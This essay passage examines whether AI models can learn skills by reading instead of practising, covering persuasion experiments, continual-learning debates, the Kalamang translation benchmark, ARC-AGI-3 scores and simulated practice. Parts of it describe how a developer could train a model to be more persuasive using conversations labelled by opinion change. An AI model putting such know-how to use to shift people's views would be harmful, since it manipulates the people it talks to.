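This result is weaker evidence about feedback than the larger experiments. The second and third stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the third. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may also have needed to learn what an ordinary argument looks like, whereas the Llama models in the larger experiments had already learned to converse. The texts by GPT-4 persuaded people no more than a neutral text did, which conflicts with most other research and raises doubts about the measurements. Dalmiere and colleagues also tested single texts rather than conversations, and did not register their plans in advance. Still, their study shows that imitation can make a weak model more persuasive, so imitation may not always fail as it did in the larger experiments.

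### How much practice the models had already

None of these experiments tested a model that had only been pre-trained. The frontier models that beat the debaters had also gone through post-training. Human ratings in post-training probably reward a model for being clear, confident and agreeable, which may also help it persuade. If so, post-training had already partly substituted for practice on people.

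The open models in the 2025 experiments had much less help of this kind. To prepare them for conversation, the researchers trained them on 100,000 example dialogues that were not specific to persuasion. Llama with 8 billion parameters then shifted opinion by about 6 points, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers in the later experiments. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it suggests that even a small model can achieve most of a canvasser's effect in this setting after training on text and example dialogues, without any record of whether an argument worked. This is evidence for the no-practice claim, although it covers only short typed conversations about politics.

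Practice on people also costs less than the LessWrong contributor expected. The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted about nine minutes on average, so the 56,283 used to train the reward model took roughly 8,400 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate paid in the later experiments, that comes to about £100,000, excluding surveys and computing. A large AI company could easily afford that. Practice at keeping someone's trust for a year would cost far more and take far longer, because each attempt would last a year.

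Practising on other models is even cheaper. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes 3-billion-parameter models that practised persuading an 8-billion-parameter model. They became more persuasive, though still less so than frontier models. The improvement carried over to two models they had not practised on, which makes it less likely that they had merely found a quirk of one listener. But all the listeners were language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

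Developers could also learn from their ordinary users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and occasionally one presumably writes that the chatbot has changed their mind. A developer could collect those conversations and train a model on the messages before that point, though it would not know whether an argument had worked on users who said nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not share its transcripts with outsiders, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion to train a more persuasive model.

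## How AI systems pick up new skills after training

A developer can train a language model on the results of its conversations, but someone who uses the finished model usually can't. When a company releases a model, it freezes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that handles an angry customer badly on Monday will have the same weights on Tuesday, and the failure can affect its later responses only if its input includes some record of the conversation.

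Patel (2025) compares this to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, each pupil gets only one attempt. As soon as she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker, and when he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions. Patel says no child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he has the pupils write the instructions themselves, and argues that even an endless line of pupils could not write anything that would let a newcomer play well on the first try.

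### What notes can pass on

Patel bases the comparison on more than 100 hours of trying to get models to help with his podcast. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement disappeared at the end of the session. He also used a coding assistant that summarises its own work when a session gets long. The assistant often undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

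Researchers call improvement within a session in-context learning. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes it as

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*; *θ*),

which means that the probabilities of each possible reply *y* depend on the earlier material in the prompt *P*, the new request *x* and the weights *θ*. Patel's rewritten paragraph changed *P* but left *θ* alone. In these terms, his saxophone argument is that for some skills no *P* can do the work of a change in *θ*.

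This is hard to deny for the saxophone, which takes trained lips and fingers, but it is less clear for the work Patel describes. He could have saved his rewritten paragraphs and shown them to the model in the next session, and the coding assistant's summary could have included the reason. Every pupil in the comparison is also a beginner, whereas a model starts each new session with everything it learned in training. For many tasks, a better comparison would be a clarinettist who reads notes about the saxophone, or Nigel Richards with his French word list.

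### Whether imitation teaches a system to keep learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that a network with fixed weights can't imitate a long process of learning. Suppose a program learns an Atari game from scratch by changing its own weights over a million steps. A developer trains a second network, of the same type as a language model, to predict every move the program makes along the way, and then fixes the second network's weights. In Byrnes's view, this network won't be able to learn as the program did, because it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing any of its own weights. In practice, the only way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning program rather than imitating it.

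The text used in pre-training comes from people whose brains changed as they learned. According to Byrnes, a model trained on this text can learn to write like someone who has spent a month on a branch of mathematics, but it can't learn to go through years of development in a field the text doesn't cover. He proposes a thought experiment in which a developer removes every trace of linear algebra from the training text, trains a model on the rest, and then gives it linear algebra textbooks to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

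Byrnes's reason is that the concepts build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without knowing what a matrix is, and a model has only a fixed number of layers of calculation in which to work through the whole chain of concepts before it produces the next word. Critics reply that a model can write down its intermediate results and continue from there. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence rather than 100. Byrnes answers that the notes only lengthen the textbook, because the model has to interpret them again each time within the same 100 layers. One critic suggests that further training could teach a model to write explanations it can use, but agrees that current models are bad at this.

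If Byrnes is right, the limit he describes matters more for scientific discovery than for social skill. A model that starts work in a hospital needs few concepts that nobody has written about, because novels and memoirs already cover pride, rank and embarrassment. It mostly lacks knowledge of the particular people there, such as which surgeon resents questions. Byrnes also warns against concluding from his argument that language models can't become superintelligent.

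### Memories, documents and retraining

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replies to Patel that models don't have to learn as people do, just as an airliner doesn't have to fly like a bird. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. His evidence that ChatGPT's memory feature has become far better for him is thin support for that claim. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. One difference is how long the result lasts. A model may adapt well to a customer during a conversation but have to start again the next day.

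*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a way to make the result last. After each task, the model writes short memories that will always be in its context, such as a note that the company prefers German, and longer documents that it can look up. The essay gives the example of a model that can take in a million tokens at once and needs half of them for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the remaining space lasts

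(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model, which could take over the memories and shorten them. The essay concedes that the system would gain information between releases but would not become more intelligent. It also outlines a way to train models to write better memories by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them, but the author has not tried this.

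Writing good memories takes theory of mind, because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy will lack and how it will respond to the note. Bad memories can do harm. According to the essay, the model Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up notes that have nothing to do with the request. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related problem. When a prompt covers several tasks, learning one can interfere with another, even though no weights change.

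When a model deals with people, its memories would help most with facts. A note that a client's husband died in March could spare her a careless question from any copy of the model. Advice about when to stop talking would help only if the model could recognize when someone is bored.

Developers could also keep retraining a model on what happened while it worked. One reader who replied to Patel's essay imagines them doing this every week and eventually every day. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys old abilities. Researchers disagree about how serious it is for the largest models. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, mentions evidence that larger language models might forget more, while *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which larger models forget less. According to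 the second article, a bigger problem now is that language models' existing knowledge doesn't help them learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope, whereas a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher who replied to Patel, thinks that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its attempts, does something similar. Greenblatt argues that current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that they are improving at both. He adds that many people consider learning quickly on the job part of intelligence. On that view, the claim that intelligence reduces the need for practice is partly true by definition, and a model that excels in exams but needs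 thousands of attempts to learn a new job would lack an important part of intelligence.

Developers' behaviour suggests that reading is often not enough for current models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes an industry that builds environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach is doomed if models will soon learn as people do. The models had presumably read plenty about Excel in pre-training, yet developers still paid for practice. But cost may be part of the reason, since it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy the model than to have every copy work it out from the manual.

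### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. This makes it a good test of learning from a book, because a model is unlikely to have met much of it in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and then asked them to translate new sentences. One person learned from the same materials for comparison. The researchers scored translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation:

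| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who used the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The models did not practice with feedback, so whatever they learned about Kalamang came from reading. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. But one self-taught reader is a low standard, and a fluent speaker would presumably have done much better.

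The grammar itself seems to have contributed little. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and their translations, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model trained on translated sentences also did about as well as a language model with the grammar book. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

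The benchmark also supplies much of what a translator needs in an easy-to-use form. Its medium-length extract, about 50,000 tokens long, contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the complete bilingual word list, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark. The benchmark also includes 375 pairs of sentences. Just as Richards already knew how to play the game, a model given these materials can already translate between other languages and has learned concepts such as verbs and plurals. Kalamang is therefore an easier test than Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra, in which the concepts would be new.

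Both results support the idea that a good reader can learn a skill from text that shows people using it. They give less support to learning from stated rules. The negotiators who improved by watching others fit the same pattern. This suggests that models could save examples in the memories they write for themselves. Instead of recording that a client dislikes pressure, a model could save the three exchanges in which she pulled back, and a later copy might learn more from those. However, a translator doesn't have to respond to someone's reaction to the translation, so the Kalamang studies leave open whether examples would be enough to learn how to handle a conversation.

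In these studies, the model has the book in its context and keeps nothing after the session ends. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the same benchmark to study how to move a text's content into a model's weights, the step Patel says is missing.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple video games on a grid of coloured squares. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A player might press a key, see a block move, and discover several moves later that the block opens a door. The score takes into account how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it measures how much practice the system needs as well as whether it succeeds.

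People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every company's models to the games in the same way. On another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. That score can't be compared with the other models' scores. But the weights were presumably the same on both harnesses, so the gap between Astra's two scores suggests that what a system keeps from its earlier moves, and in what form, makes a large difference. This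 favours Lambert's side of the dispute, although the second harness may also have helped in other ways.

These scores measure learning through interaction, so they can't support the claim that a system can acquire skills by reading. They are more relevant to the claim that intelligence reduces the need for practice, because the models now work out an unfamiliar game in far fewer moves than their predecessors did. But part of the gain may come from practice before the test. Developers knew what kind of games to expect and could train models on similar ones, which would have given the models practice at exploring new games.

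Games also give much faster and clearer feedback than people do. Each game is short, so success is weak evidence of what a system retains after months of work, which is Patel's worry.

### Practising on a simulated world

A system that can't practise a task directly might practise in a simulation of it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. At each move it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who would win. Training then adjusted the network to predict the actual winner and the moves the search had preferred, so later searches began with better estimates.

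AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and became stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. Someone who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000, less than 1% as many. AlphaZero therefore practiced very quickly rather than using intelligence in place of practice. The method worked because the rules of chess determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won, so simulated games provide the same practice as real ones.

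In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala argues that simulation could also reduce the time it takes to become an expert in less orderly fields. He agrees that expertise takes practice with feedback, but experts also imagine an action's effects before trying it. A firefighter may picture where to attach a rescue harness and whether it would put dangerous force on the victim. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they simulate events mentally. Sotala expects a machine with more working memory to handle many more, and to follow several possibilities at once.

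His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special knowledge of most of the topics but beat intelligence analysts who could see classified information. In the first year they had an error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of about 65% would score 0.25, and one who always gave it about 57% would score 0.37. Careful reasoning evidently replaced much of the experience that analysts had in particular topics. But the superforecasters did practise forecasting itself, in a tournament that scored their predictions.

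One of Sotala's own examples shows the limit of simulation. A professor used three causes to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market, and expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer failing factories than it had said it would. A simulation with a thousand causes would have been wrong in the same way if it had also assumed that the government would do what it said. The professor could add the government's caution to his model only after seeing what it did.

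Practice with simulated people has the same weakness. Suppose a model negotiates for job candidates and can ask for a salary increase of either £2,000 or £5,000. Employers always agree to £2,000. When asked for £5,000, some agree and the rest refuse any increase. The larger request is better on average if more than 40% of employers agree to it. If 60% of the simulated employers agree but only 30% of real ones do, the model will learn to ask for £5,000 and will gain £1,500 on average instead of £2,000. A million rehearsals would not correct this, because they would only establish the simulated rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The models that practised on copies of themselves in SOTOPIA run this risk, as does a gymnast who mentally rehearses on a springboard she has never used.

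Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object to simulated experience in general. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations. They have an interest in this conclusion because they founded a company to build systems that learn from their own experience. Simulation can still be useful, because a simulator can be wrong about many things and still teach the right choice. In the salary example, simulated employers who agreed 10% of the time would also be badly wrong, but the model would correctly learn to ask for £2,000.

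More data about people might make the simulations more accurate. Sotala cites research in which software used people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. But knowing that someone is anxious or outgoing isn't enough to predict how they will answer a particular request. Sotala also reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of occupations in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters are among those who perform well, while those who perform badly include clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and personnel selectors. Most of the people in this second group have to judge other people and seldom learn whether they were right. Developers building realistic simulated people would often lack that feedback too.

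A modest amount of real practice could correct a bad simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that 12 of 20 employers will agree to £5,000, but only about six do in 20 real negotiations. If the simulation were right, a result of six or fewer would occur only about once in 150 times, so this would be good evidence that it is wrong. But the model would still count a negotiation as a success if the employer agreed and then resented the new recruit for a year.
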